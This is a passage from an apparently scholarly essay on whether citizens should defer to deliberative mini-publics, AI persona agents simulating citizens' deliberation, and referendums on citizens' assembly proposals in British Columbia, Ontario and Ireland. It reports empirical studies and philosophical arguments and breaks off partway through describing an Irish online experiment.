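The other defence is that citizens should trust the participants because the participants are like them. Lafont accepts this in one sense, since the participants are ordinary people without political careers to protect. But a representative sample contains all of the society's disagreements. Someone who trusts Oxfam's recommendations on poverty cannot also trust the opposite recommendations from a chamber of commerce. When a mini-public splits, both sides have heard the same arguments, and a citizen who was not there does not know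 which side she would have joined. If she reads the briefing to find out, she is trusting her own judgement rather than the mini-public's.

The participants' answers also match the public's at first but often diverge from them after deliberation, which is the reason for holding a deliberative poll instead of an ordinary one. Lafont therefore thinks presenting their conclusions as the voice of the people would be usurpation. She says the key question is "whether the counterfactual or the actual people should rule".

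Fishkin finds this objection unpersuasive. If a jury voted once before the trial and once after it, nobody would convict or acquit on the basis of the first vote. A government also has to follow some majority, and he would rather it followed one that had thought about the question. The jury comparison supports listening to the second vote, but the same twelve people cast both votes. In Australia, the participants had heard evidence that the millions who had to live with the result had not.

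A better reply combines the two defences, using Estlund's test that a procedure be reliable and acceptable to all reasonable people. A mini-public can pass this test without being the best judge. Experts might judge better, but in Estlund's argument the suspicion of hidden bias counts against them, and random selection answers much of that suspicion for a mini-public. The mini-public's resemblance to the population then serves as a protection against bias, which doesn't require treating the participants as if they were the people. Lafont's dilemma does not refute this defence, but supporters of the defence would still have to show why reasonable people should accept a mini-public's decision when they could vote on the matter themselves.

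Lafont also discusses an example from Philip Pettit. A country's mild sentencing laws are working well, but then an offender who received a light sentence commits a horrific crime. Politicians stir up public anger and demand harsher sentences that would do more harm than good. Pettit would give control of sentencing to a commission that included experts and a cross-section of the public. Lafont replies that a country is safe from such campaigns only when its citizens have settled the question for themselves. She thinks no demagogue could bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most Europeans have firmly rejected it.

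Her example is weaker than it looks. When France abolished the death penalty in 1981, polls showed that most French people wanted to keep it, and British MPs had also acted against public opinion in 1965. In both countries, the decision came before public opinion settled against the death penalty. But elected politicians made the decision, and voters could have removed them for it, which they could not do to a mini-public that had disbanded.

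### What makes deference blind

Lafont argues that an empowered mini-public demands blind deference from everyone else. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, counts this among the more persuasive objections to such bodies. Lafont's critics reply that sensible people defer to others all the time. Goodin gives the example of a passenger who obeys the captain of a sinking ship because she judges that the escape needs coordinating and that the captain is the obvious person to do it. In his view, deference is not blind when people use their own judgement about whom to trust.

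Lafont (2020) answers by distinguishing three meanings of "blind" in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*. Deference is *informationally* blind if a citizen knows nothing about the issue, and *reflectively* blind if she has no reason to defer to this particular person or group. It is *politically* blind if she has no reason to expect the decision to be the one she would have made herself with the relevant information. Lafont objects only to political blindness. A voter who follows her party on a bill she has never read is not politically blind if she shares the party's aims. But someone who obeys majorities because Estlund has convinced her that they are usually right is politically blind, however carefully she has thought about it. A correct decision might still go against her own values.

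Lafont argues that free consent does not change this. Citizens might authorise a dictator to make every decision and keep the right to withdraw their consent later, but she denies that they would be governing themselves in the meantime. *On blind deference in Open Democracy*, by Palle Bech-Pedersen, applies a similar test to Hélène Landemore's proposal to give randomly selected assemblies a central role in government. Bech-Pedersen argues that authorising selection by lot does not give citizens enough control, although the direct votes in Landemore's model do give them some.

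By Lafont's own definition, however, following a mini-public is often not politically blind. Suppose a mini-public favours a measure by 70 to 30 and accurately shows what an informed public would think. Then 70 per cent of citizens would side with the majority if informed, and a citizen with no idea which side she would join has a 70 per cent chance of being among them. She therefore has more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does, although Lafont writes that citizens have no such reason. Lafont accepts the same reasoning elsewhere, agreeing that deference is not blind in Goodin's example of a citizen who obeys majorities because of a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person her way as often as possible.

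Her objection is stronger when citizens know more about themselves. A member of a small religious group may have good reason to expect that her informed views would usually lose. Her chance of agreeing with the majority could be well below a half, and if mini-publics decided everything, she might lose every time.

### Following one's better-informed counterpart

Goodin suggests that a citizen should look at the participants who started out agreeing with her and see how many changed their minds. If most did, she can reasonably suppose that she would have too, and revise her opinion. He does not recommend simply adopting the majority's view.

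In the Japanese poll, for example, 69 of every 100 participants supported individual accounts at first and 29 did at the end. Even if all 29 had supported them from the start, 40 of the original 69 must have changed their minds. A supporter watching at home could therefore conclude that at least 58 per cent of the participants who had agreed with her no longer did.

The same method gives a different answer for the hundred voters described earlier. If they formed a mini-public and learned the facts, they would reject the measure, but only the 25 members of bloc Z, or 38 per cent of the 65 original supporters, would have changed their minds. A supporter who knew only these figures should conclude that she would probably have kept her opinion, even though the mini-public rejected the measure. Goodin's advice can thus lead most citizens to disagree with the mini-public they are consulting. If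 the supporter also learned which fact had persuaded bloc Z, she could check whether she had been wrong about it, and the percentages would no longer matter much.

André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg propose a compromise that they call semi-blind deference. They think a citizen may follow a mini-public without further study if it confirms what she already believed. If it contradicts her, or if she is undecided, she should usually look at other sources and at the participants' arguments. She should also look more closely if the result is narrow, such as 52 to 48. With about 500 randomly chosen participants, chance alone can move a result by more than four points in either direction.

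Lafont finds all of this sensible and doesn't consider it blind deference, because citizens who follow the advice are making up their own minds. She is worried about passive citizens who have no opinion and vote however the mini-public recommends. In her example, they raise support for a measure from 65 to 80 per cent, which makes its opponents look more isolated than they are. About 43 per cent of all voters would have to be passive for that to happen, but far fewer could change a result. If 45 per cent of the voters who had thought about a measure supported it, total support would reach 50 per cent once one voter in eleven was a passive supporter.

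This is a real drawback, but when passive voters have no mini-public to follow, they vote with a party, a newspaper or a friend, or they stay at home. A mini-public may well be a better guide than most of these, so the objection is mainly a reason not to present the final tally as evidence of people's considered views.

### Making a decision one's own

Lafont also objects that people can obey a decision blindly, but cannot make it their own that way. This objection applies whether or not a mini-public would agree with an absent citizen. Suppose a majority decides to allow the gene editing of human embryos, and a citizen accepts this because the majority is probably right. She still does not know whether the practice is harmless or merely worth the risk, or whether accepting it commits her to other policies she rejects. Until she knows the reasons, she cannot fit the decision into the rest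 of what she believes.

Lafont's account of what it takes to understand a law is persuasive, but hardly any citizen meets that standard for most laws. She does not insist on it in every case. As Goodin points out, she accepts that people will go on disagreeing, and asks only that they be able to contest laws and demand reasons for them. He wonders how much this differs from the trust in procedures that she criticises in others. Lafont answers that a court must at least give reasons for its ruling, which the loser can use to reopen the argument, while the loser of a secret ballot learns only the vote count. A mini-public could publish its reasons too, so her answer is a stronger case for open procedures than against mini-publics.

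Thomas Christiano thinks Lafont's arguments against replacing elections with random selection are good but insufficient, because they do not deal with the problems that make people want to replace elections, such as how little most voters know about politics. Lafont (2020), in *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts*, replies that these worries are either populist or epistocratic (favouring rule by the knowledgeable). She thinks both have anti-democratic roots, and that one should criticise them rather than try to satisfy them. This reply is too quick, because wanting voters to get what they want can itself be a reason to worry that they do not know what they are voting for, and the changes of opinion in deliberative polls suggest that this worry is justified.

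Lafont does have a use for those changes. She would let mini-publics challenge the public and the government without giving them the power to decide:

- A minority could use a mini-public to *contest* majority opinion. It is one thing for campaigners to say they are right, and another to show that a random sample of the country came round to their view after studying it.
- Citizens could use one to *watch* their government. She notes that 85 per cent of Americans supported background checks on gun sales that could not get through the legislature. If an informed sample agreed with the public, politicians could no longer blame the policy's popularity on ignorance.
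- A mini-public could *anticipate* questions that the public has not yet noticed, such as the consequences of a trade agreement that officials are negotiating in secret, and say which of them deserve a public debate.

Fishkin fears that mini-publics without power would be mere talk. But advice can have great influence, as when South Korea's government followed a deliberative poll in 2017 and resumed construction of two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. Lafont also allows mini-publics some power to decide. She approves of a proposal in which citizens choose a topic, a mini-public examines it, and only the recommendations that survive go to parliament. But she rejects a mini-public that sends its decisions straight to the government without involving the citizens.

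Fishkin's ideal is closer to hers than their dispute suggests. With the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, he has proposed a Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay everyone to take part in discussions like those of a deliberative poll. If nearly everyone came, this would be the national equivalent of telling Z the facts and voting again, and few people would have to defer to deliberations they had missed.

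### When nobody was in the room

Unlike the members of a mini-public, nobody in an extrapolated population has deliberated. Part of Lafont's case is weaker against such a population. A deliberative poll gives an absent citizen only indirect evidence of what she would have thought, but an extrapolator can in principle give each person an answer about herself. If it is accurate, a member of Z can learn that *she* would change her mind, without guessing from strangers who once agreed with her. Lafont says politically blind citizens lack exactly this reason to defer. If the extrapolator models everyone, there is also no sampling error and no bias from people declining to take part.

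But the final decision still comes from a vote count. A member of bloc X might learn that her extrapolated self agrees with her completely and was outvoted 60 to 40. Her extrapolated self's view gives her no reason to accept that result. She would not be deferring blindly, because she would already know that the decision goes against her informed judgement, but she still would not be governing herself.

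The usurpation charge is stronger against an extrapolated population. Lafont warns that the participants in a mini-public are unusually dangerous usurpers, because their resemblance to the public hides how far their views have moved from the public's. A counterpart that carries a citizen's own name hides the change even better. Participants in a deliberative poll can also change only so much in a weekend, whereas a designer can give an extrapolated population decades of imagined argument and upbringing. The claim that the population mirrors the public weakens as the designer adds more of these changes.

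Mini-publics are also harder to rig than extrapolated populations. Lafont values random selection partly because politicians and lobbyists cannot choose who takes part. They could still try to slant the briefing, but the participants can complain about it, ask the experts awkward questions and refuse to be persuaded. An extrapolated population has no independent members who could do this, because whoever controls the model controls both the briefing and how the members respond to it.

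No one can question the members afterwards either. The Australian participants could explain on television why they had given up on a directly elected president, and viewers could judge their reasons. Researchers could interview the voters from the Dallas poll again a year later. An extrapolator might supply reasons for each counterpart's vote, but no living person would have found them convincing yet. Good reasons should persuade real people who hear them, and a deliberative poll is one way to test whether they do. Its organisers could give an extrapolator the briefing and the participants' first answers, ask it to predict their second answers, and compare its predictions with the actual results. A close match would be good evidence that the extrapolator can predict what people think after a weekend of discussion, but little evidence that it would be accurate for an idealisation that went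 much further.

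## Language models as stand-ins for citizens

Researchers can use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to attempt what a deliberative poll does, but faster and more cheaply. They instruct a model to answer as a particular person or type of person and ask it how that person would vote. A model instructed this way is called a persona agent.

Such an agent might predict what someone would choose today, predict what she would choose after studying and discussing the question, or take a position on her behalf. Only the second is extrapolation. The first is closer to ordinary polling, and an agent that takes a position for her could rely on either prediction.

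*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents for small investors, whose mutual funds now vote for them at company meetings. Each agent would learn its owner's preferences and vote as she would. As models improved, it might instead vote as she would if she had far more time and knowledge, an idea the paper credits to Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. The investor would be using the same product, but its purpose would no longer be to copy her vote.

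### Predicting present opinions

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether persona agents' answers match the opinions of the population they represent in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They used 640 invented Koreans, each with a short life story, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona answered eight policy questions from two national surveys by choosing between two positions, such as putting the environment or economic growth first.

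With the study's main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of Korean survey respondents choosing it by an average of 31 percentage points. Guessing an even split on every question would have given an average error of only about 9 points. Nearly all the personas preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents. On housing support, the personas split 98 to 2 and the respondents 53 to 47.

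The personas were also only about as accurate as chance at predicting which of two groups would favour a position more. They matched the direction found in the surveys in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. The other five models missed the public's answers by 23 to 31 points, and none matched the direction in a majority of comparisons.

The average gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic facts, but adding a full life story did not narrow it further (31 points). The researchers also tried the original questionnaires, which offered longer lists of options. On three environmental questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options 4 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 per cent for two matching personas. Demographic facts are a poor guide to what an individual thinks,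 and the personas' similar answers obscured this.

### Debates and sealed monologues

The researchers then put the personas into groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona read the discussion so far and spoke once. A private survey recorded each persona's position before the debate and after each round. The debates looked healthy. The personas gave reasons, answered each other and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons. Between 35 and 50 per cent of them changed sides.

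The researchers tested whether the personas were persuading one another by running the same groups as *sealed monologues*, in which each persona spoke three times but saw only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the monologues and debates ended with nearly the same split of opinion, differing by an average of less than half a persona per group of six. On the choice between the environment and growth, GPT-6-sol's groups started evenly split and ended with an average of 5.7 personas for the environment in both formats. Other speakers had a small effect in individual groups, mostly on the one question that had initially divided the personas.

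Two other results count against treating a sealed monologue as a fair simulation of private reflection, although people do also change their minds when they think alone. On six of seven questions, groups that began unanimous for opposite positions ended close together, which suggests that the model tended towards the same answer wherever the personas started. And when the researchers added one line restating a persona's starting position, the rate of changing sides in the main model fell from about half to almost none, though a considered judgement should not depend on such a reminder.

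Reading the transcripts would not have revealed the problem, because groups in which no persona changed sides scored at least as well as the others on almost every measure of discussion quality.

### The Shin-Kori test

Jang and colleagues also compared their agents with real people, using the 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish two reactors at Shin-Kori. According to Participedia, the organisers invited 500 people, and 478 came to the orientation. They received a 70-page sourcebook, with a chapter from each side, and met for a three-day final session. Jung (2017) reported that the 471 who voted favoured finishing the reactors by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent, and that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views. President Moon Jae-in accepted the result and set aside an election pledge to halt construction, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president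 accepts public decision*.

The researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey, sampled to match the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. They gave each agent the age, sex, province, occupation and party of the person it was based on, but not that person's opinion of the reactors. Each agent answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and then debated in a group of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of finishing the reactors among those who chose a side.

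| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

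All six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping construction of the reactors, so a government relying on any of them would have received the opposite of the real panel's advice. Information slightly raised support for the reactors in the real panel but lowered it in five of the six simulated ones.

The real panel's percentages look steady because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent of the panel. As a share of the whole panel, support for finishing the reactors rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for stopping from about 28 to 39 per cent. Much of an extrapolator's task was therefore to predict how undecided people would make up their minds.

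When the researchers asked about the outcome without assigning a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended finishing the reactors, so a lack of information about the outcome did not cause their errors. Giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than 2 points closer to the real panel.

A further experiment showed how little the agents responded to each other. The researchers gave each agent an argument against its position and varied only its stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 per cent of agents changed sides when told the argument was their own previous statement, 34 per cent when told it came from an expert and 18 per cent when told it came from another participant.

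The simulation left out much of the real event. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, heard no experts and had no moderators, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A fuller simulation might do better, but in five of the six models, the agents' opinions already differed significantly from the panel's at the start, before any of these differences could matter.

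### The wrong kind of change

Language models also mispredicted how Americans' views would change. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models answer as each participant in America in One Room, the 2019 poll near Dallas, based on 13 demographic facts about that person. The models answered the poll's questions before and after reading a briefing. The real participants' hostility toward supporters of the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while that of GPT-5.1's personas rose by 0.50 points. Three other models' personas became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

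Wali and Tayyab then replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles on the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Partisan hostility still fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas, more than three times the change in people who had spent a weekend discussing politics. The comparison with people is unequal, since the agents only read a briefing and the participants also met each other, but this difference cannot explain why unrelated articles reduced hostility. A shift in the right direction therefore does not show that an agent has responded to the arguments.

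Simulated groups also lack the variety of opinion that deliberation is meant to work on. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses 1,980 runs in which groups of five agents discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies, 12 topics in all. Measured by the distance between members' survey answers, the agents began about a third as far apart as the human participants. The humans moved closer together as they deliberated, while the agents stayed where they were or drifted slightly apart.

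Flechtner also measured whether deliberation made participants' reasoning fit their conclusions. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their views of the relevant considerations are with how similarly they rank the policies. A group scores well if the pairs who agree more about the considerations also rank the policies more alike. Human assemblies gained 0.099 on this index, while the agents gained only 0.029, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate.

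In a small pilot, Flechtner added value profiles based on real participants' answers to the agents' instructions. This made the groups more varied than human ones, but the index did not improve, and the agents still did not deliberate as people do.

### Agents for particular people

Agents that represent particular people might do better than invented personas. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), includes an experiment first published in 2024 and based on Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online exercise, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained models on half the participants and tested them on the other half. For each person in the test, the models used demographic facts, including political orientation, to predict which proposal the person had picked.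 The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.68 per cent of the time.

That is better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In most comparisons, the models were also more accurate than assuming that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing ones always choose Bolsonaro's. But they predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and graduates more accurately than people without degrees.

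When agents' predictions decide a vote, uneven accuracy can change the result. Suppose agents predict the votes of the hundred people described earlier, 65 of whom support the measure. If the agents are right about 77 per cent of the people on each side, they predict about 58 votes in favour and the measure passes. If they are right about 70 per cent of supporters and 90 per cent of opponents, their overall accuracy is still 77 per cent, but they predict only 49 votes in favour and the measure fails.

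Habermolt, a public website, collects much richer information. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and joins online deliberations when she is absent. The agent writes an opinion for her and ranks proposed joint statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developers do not report how accurately agents match users' own votes, and instead look for indirect signs that the agents represent users faithfully.

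Opinions that Habermolt agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user on the topic. This comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the model's habits were replacing the users' views. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Users can correct anything their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent ever revised one, though the others may have been satisfied with what their agent wrote or may never have looked at it.

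*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reviews a study that built more than 50,000 AI personas from real voters' profiles to stand in for people who did not vote. The study covered 363 scenarios from national elections and participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. It tested whether the overall result stayed consistent when personas replaced absent voters. This consistency was easier to achieve with voting rules that share out influence proportionally than with winner-takes-all rules.

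This is useful for measuring how much bad predictions damage a result, but it does not measure whether each absent voter was represented faithfully. If agents wrongly give one voter's support to a project and wrongly withhold another's, the total stays the same and both voters are misrepresented. Pournaras concludes that participation is "irreplaceable".

### Why ballots cannot validate reflection

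None of these three projects tested predictions of what people would think after reflecting. Even predicting people's present choices perfectly would not show that an agent could do this. Suppose two models both reproduce the hundred voters' result of 65 to 35, but one predicts that bloc Z will change sides on learning the facts and the other predicts that nobody will. The ballots fit both models equally well, and checking which prediction is right would require the voters to actually learn the facts and reconsider.

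A person's choices reflect her mistakes as well as her values. This is a problem for anyone who might argue that a model which predicts thousands of her choices must have captured her values, and that her reflective choices follow from those values. A model trained to match Z's ballots has to reproduce Z's misconception, and a closer match does not show how Z's members would react to a correction.

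The Shin-Kori figures illustrate the gap between the two tasks. Claude-Haiku-5.5 came closest to the panel's initial opinion and was the only model with no statistically significant difference from it. After the information stage, it was almost 25 points from the panel's opinion, further than any other model except DeepSeek-V4.1.

A deliberative poll supplies the missing record, so the best available test is the one suggested earlier, of predicting participants' second answers from their first. A strict version would have four steps:

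1. Interview people who are about to take part in a deliberative poll and record their first answers.
2. Give the extrapolator these records and the briefing, and lock away its prediction of each person's final answer.
3. Let the participants deliberate and survey them again. Survey a control group twice without deliberation.
4. Compare the predictions with the final answers person by person.

Sealing the predictions matters because a model's training data may include the results of past polls, as was apparently the case for all six models in the Korean study. Comparing individuals matters because totals can hide errors. Suppose ten of 100 participants switch from support to opposition and ten others switch from opposition to support. A forecast that nobody will change their mind gets the total exactly right and is correct about 80 of the 100 participants, but it predicts none of the effects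 of deliberation. An extrapolator has to beat that forecast. In the Korean poll's final session, where support moved from 59.3 to 59.2 per cent, a forecast of no change would have predicted the total better than any of the models did.

Wali and Tayyab recommend a related check for simulations of opinion change. They would first run a small deliberative poll on the same subject, then reject any model whose personas move the wrong way on questions of political identity. If a model's personas move too far, they would scale down the shifts. Scaling would correct the average shift but would not show which people had changed their minds.

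Some studies already collect part of the data needed to test an extrapolator. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses surveys from before and after real deliberations, including some with control groups. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured opinions at the start, after private reflection, and again after group discussion. With these three measurements, a tester could find out whether an extrapolator predicts the effects of private reflection, those of group discussion, or neither.

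### What better models could fix

So far, more capable models have not matched the public more closely. In the Korean surveys, GPT-6-sol missed by 31 points and the older GPT-4.1-mini by 30. Flechtner reports a separate study of 54 models in which newer, larger and reasoning models did not consistently match citizens' patterns of reasoning better than the others. But these comparisons are weak evidence about future models, because nobody had trained the models tested specifically to predict how citizens change their minds.

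Some of the errors look fixable. Researchers could train a model on survey data to vary its answers as a real population does, instead of giving almost every persona the same one. They could also train it on before-and-after records from real deliberations to predict how people answer after deliberating. Changing only the instructions has had mixed results. When Wali and Tayyab let agents see each other's responses, GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on fewer questions, but Gemini's changes grew from 6.5 to 18 times the size of the human ones.

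Other errors come from missing information. No model can work out an individual's opinion of nuclear power from her age, sex, province, occupation and party if people who share all five disagree. Longer interviews would help, but they would take more time and intrude more on privacy. Chance also limits accuracy, because a participant's final view may depend on who sits at her table. The most accurate prediction might then be that she has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the measure, and someone would have to decide how to count that as a vote.

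More training cannot help a language model predict what people's most idealised selves would think, because there is no record of what people think after the centuries of growing up together that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might require.

### What a perfect model would leave unsolved

Even if a model could perfectly predict what everyone would think after a weekend of deliberation, people would still have lost control over the result. The same would be true if it perfectly predicted their present votes, but extrapolation would add other difficulties.

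People would find it hard to correct their agents. An investor can see at once when an agent meant to copy her vote gets it wrong. But if the agent is meant to vote as she would after studying the question, her disagreement does not show that the agent is wrong, because she has not studied it. Fulay and colleagues want investors to receive the reasons for each vote and to adjust their agents when they disagree. However, an investor who keeps adjusting her agent until it agrees with her turns it back into a copy of her present self, and if her adjustments have no effect, she cannot hold the agent to account.

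Somebody would also have to choose the briefing, and a perfect model would make that choice more dangerous. The organisers of a real deliberative poll can afford to hold it only once, with both sides watching. A government with a perfect simulator could try a thousand briefings overnight, each accurate and apparently fair, and publish the one that produced the result it wanted, even though every prediction was correct. Opponents could detect this only if they could run the simulator themselves or if the rules required the briefing to be fixed before anyone saw a result.

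Simulated deliberation also leaves the public's knowledge and preferences unchanged. Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences through an exchange of reasons, and that on Habermolt most of this exchange takes place between agents while their users are absent. The members of the Shin-Kori panel learned about earthquakes and electricity prices. If the government had perfectly simulated the panel instead, it would know what the members would have concluded, but no citizens would have learned about these subjects by taking part.

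These drawbacks matter less where people have little influence to lose. When the fund company Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for their share of its votes, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part. An agent that copied the preferences of the other 98 per cent would probably serve them better than a fund manager who knows nothing about them. Fulay and colleagues still warn that people who leave every decision to an agent may lose the ability to judge those decisions. They suggest research into agents that show their owner the view she might reach after reflection and ask whether she accepts it. She could then reject the prediction by casting a different vote.

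## Whether real publics accept what informed stand-ins choose

Several governments have held referendums on proposals written by citizens' assemblies, which are small samples of the electorate that meet for months and hear from experts. These referendums are the nearest real test of whether people endorse what their better-informed counterparts would choose.

### British Columbia and Ontario

In 2003 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up an assembly to consider how it should elect its legislature. According to the assembly's final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), organisers wrote to 23,034 people from the voters' list, of whom 1,715 expressed interest and 964 came to a selection meeting. Staff then drew one man and one woman by lot from each of the 79 electoral districts, and later added two Indigenous members. The assembly therefore matched the province in sex and region,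 but its members were unusually willing to spend eleven months on electoral systems. People who dislike the existing system may be more willing to do that.

The members studied for six weekends, held 50 public hearings and deliberated through the autumn of 2004. They preferred the single transferable vote (STV) to a mixed-member proportional system (MMP) by 123 votes to 31. Under STV, voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. MMP combines local representatives with seats that bring each party closer to its share of the vote. The members then voted 146 to 7 to recommend STV to the public.

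The referendum followed in May 2005 and asked whether to adopt the new system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform". According to the *Statement of Votes* (2010) from Elections BC, the province's electoral agency, 57.69 per cent voted yes, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. But the law required 60 per cent across the province, as well as majorities in 48 districts, so the proposal failed by 2.31 points. Turnout was 61.48 per cent of registered voters, according to Elections BC's *Report of the Chief Electoral Officer* (2006).

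The informed sample and most actual voters wanted STV, but the 42 per cent who voted no were enough to block it. A high threshold can protect basic rules from a passing mood, but the assembly's near-unanimity after eleven months was some evidence that support for STV was more than a passing mood.

The government thought voters had lacked crucial information about what the new districts would look like. It had a commission draw the boundaries, gave campaigners on each side $500,000, and put the same proposal to voters in 2009 with an equivalent threshold. Support fell to 39.09 per cent, with majorities in only 8 of 85 districts. The extra information did not necessarily cause the fall, because the campaign and the wording of the question had also changed. Still, the assembly's proposal won a majority at one election and lost heavily at the next, and both ballots named the assembly.

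Ontario's citizens' assembly had 103 randomly selected members, who worked for eight months (Rose 2007, *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*). They recommended mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) by 94 votes to 8, according to *Ontario Will Vote on Proportional Voting*, a page by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for electoral reform. Ontario's *Electoral System Referendum Act, 2007* required MMP to win 60 per cent of valid ballots and majorities in at least 64 districts. In the referendum that October, it won 36.9 per cent of the vote and, according to Garnett, a majority in only five districts. Turnout was about 52 per cent, calculated from the totals of ballots and electors in doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *2007 Ontario electoral reform referendum*.

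The two assemblies had similar tasks and methods, yet British Columbia's rejected MMP by about four to one and Ontario's recommended it almost unanimously. Each may have been right about its own province, but anyone who claimed to know which system Canadians would choose if they were informed would have to explain the difference.

### Ireland

Irish governments have put assembly recommendations to the public more often than any Canadian province has, because only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution. These referendums pass by a simple majority. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. Later assemblies, including those on abortion and gender equality, had 99 citizens and a chair.

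| Referendum | Assembly's support for change | Public vote in favour | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, voting system, 2005 | 95% | 57.7% | 61.5% | Failed (60% needed) |
| Ontario, voting system, 2007 | 92% | 36.9% | About 52% | Failed (60% needed) |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% | 62.1% | 60.5% | Passed |
| Ireland, lower age for presidential candidates, 2015 | 50% | 26.9% | 60.5% | Failed |
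| Ireland, abortion, 2018 | 87% | 66.4% | 64.1% | Passed |
| Ireland, blasphemy, 2018 | 61% | 64.9% | 43.8% | Passed |
| Ireland, definition of the family, 2024 | Recommended | 32.3% | 44.4% | Failed |
| Ireland, care in the home, 2024 | Recommended | 26.1% | 44.4% | Failed |

Irish voters sometimes voted on something different from what the assemblies had proposed. Most Convention members wanted to replace the offence of blasphemy with a provision against inciting religious hatred, but the government asked voters only to delete it. The match was closer on abortion, where the assembly wanted the constitution to let parliament legislate on the subject and the amendment did that.

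The gap between an assembly's proposal and the wording put to voters was widest in 2024. The assembly on gender equality wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's amendment committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families. Some campaigners for disabled people and carers opposed it as too weak, so a citizen who agreed with the assembly had a good reason to vote no. The amendment's heavy defeat therefore does not show that the public rejected the assembly's proposal.

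### What the referendums can show

A majority of voters sided with the assembly in four of the eight referendums. Even with independent trials, that result would be compatible with an underlying rate of agreement anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. These referendums were not independent, since two pairs took place on the same day and governments chose which recommendations to put to a vote. Ireland's government, for example, never acted on a proposal for fixed-term parliaments. The French government rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations from a citizens' convention on climate that reported in 2020, and changed or weakened another 37 per cent, according to figures cited in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2024).

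Agreement between an assembly and the public is also weak evidence of acceptance if the two agreed from the start. Polls in Ireland showed majorities for same-sex marriage before the Convention met. A harder test would be a question on which the assembly's members had changed their minds but the public had not yet. The Australian deliberative poll of 1999 came close to this, and the public voted against what the poll's participants favoured.

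Many voters also knew little about the assemblies. Germann and colleagues cite a survey in which about two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly that considered abortion, and about half could identify basic features such as random selection. Garnett cites a poll from the last week of the Ontario campaign in which 76 per cent of electors knew about the proposed change, but that figure does not show how many understood the proposal or knew who wrote it.

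Party campaigns may also have mattered, but they do not explain the whole pattern. Policy Options reports that in Ontario only the Progressive Conservatives took a clear position against the reform, and only in the last hours of the campaign. In Ireland, nearly all the large parties supported both same-sex marriage in 2015 and the 2024 amendments, but voters approved only same-sex marriage.

Even when a proposal wins, researchers cannot tell from the total how many voters trusted the assembly. Suppose a share *d* of voters support whatever it recommends, and a share *m* of the rest support the proposal on its merits. The vote in favour is then *d* + (1 − *d*)*m*. British Columbia's 57.7 per cent could mean that nobody deferred and 57.7 per cent liked the proposal. It could also mean that 15 per cent deferred and the others split evenly, or that 23 per cent deferred and only 45 per cent of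 the others liked it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary the assembly's involvement while keeping the proposal the same.

### Losing to an assembly

Germann and colleagues did this in an online experiment with 1,309 Irish adults in December 2020 and January 2021. Participants read about a plan to pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, replacing most welfare benefits, and said whether they supported it. They then read an invented account of how the country had decided. The researchers always made the decision go against the participant's view, because people who get what they want tend to accept almost any procedure.

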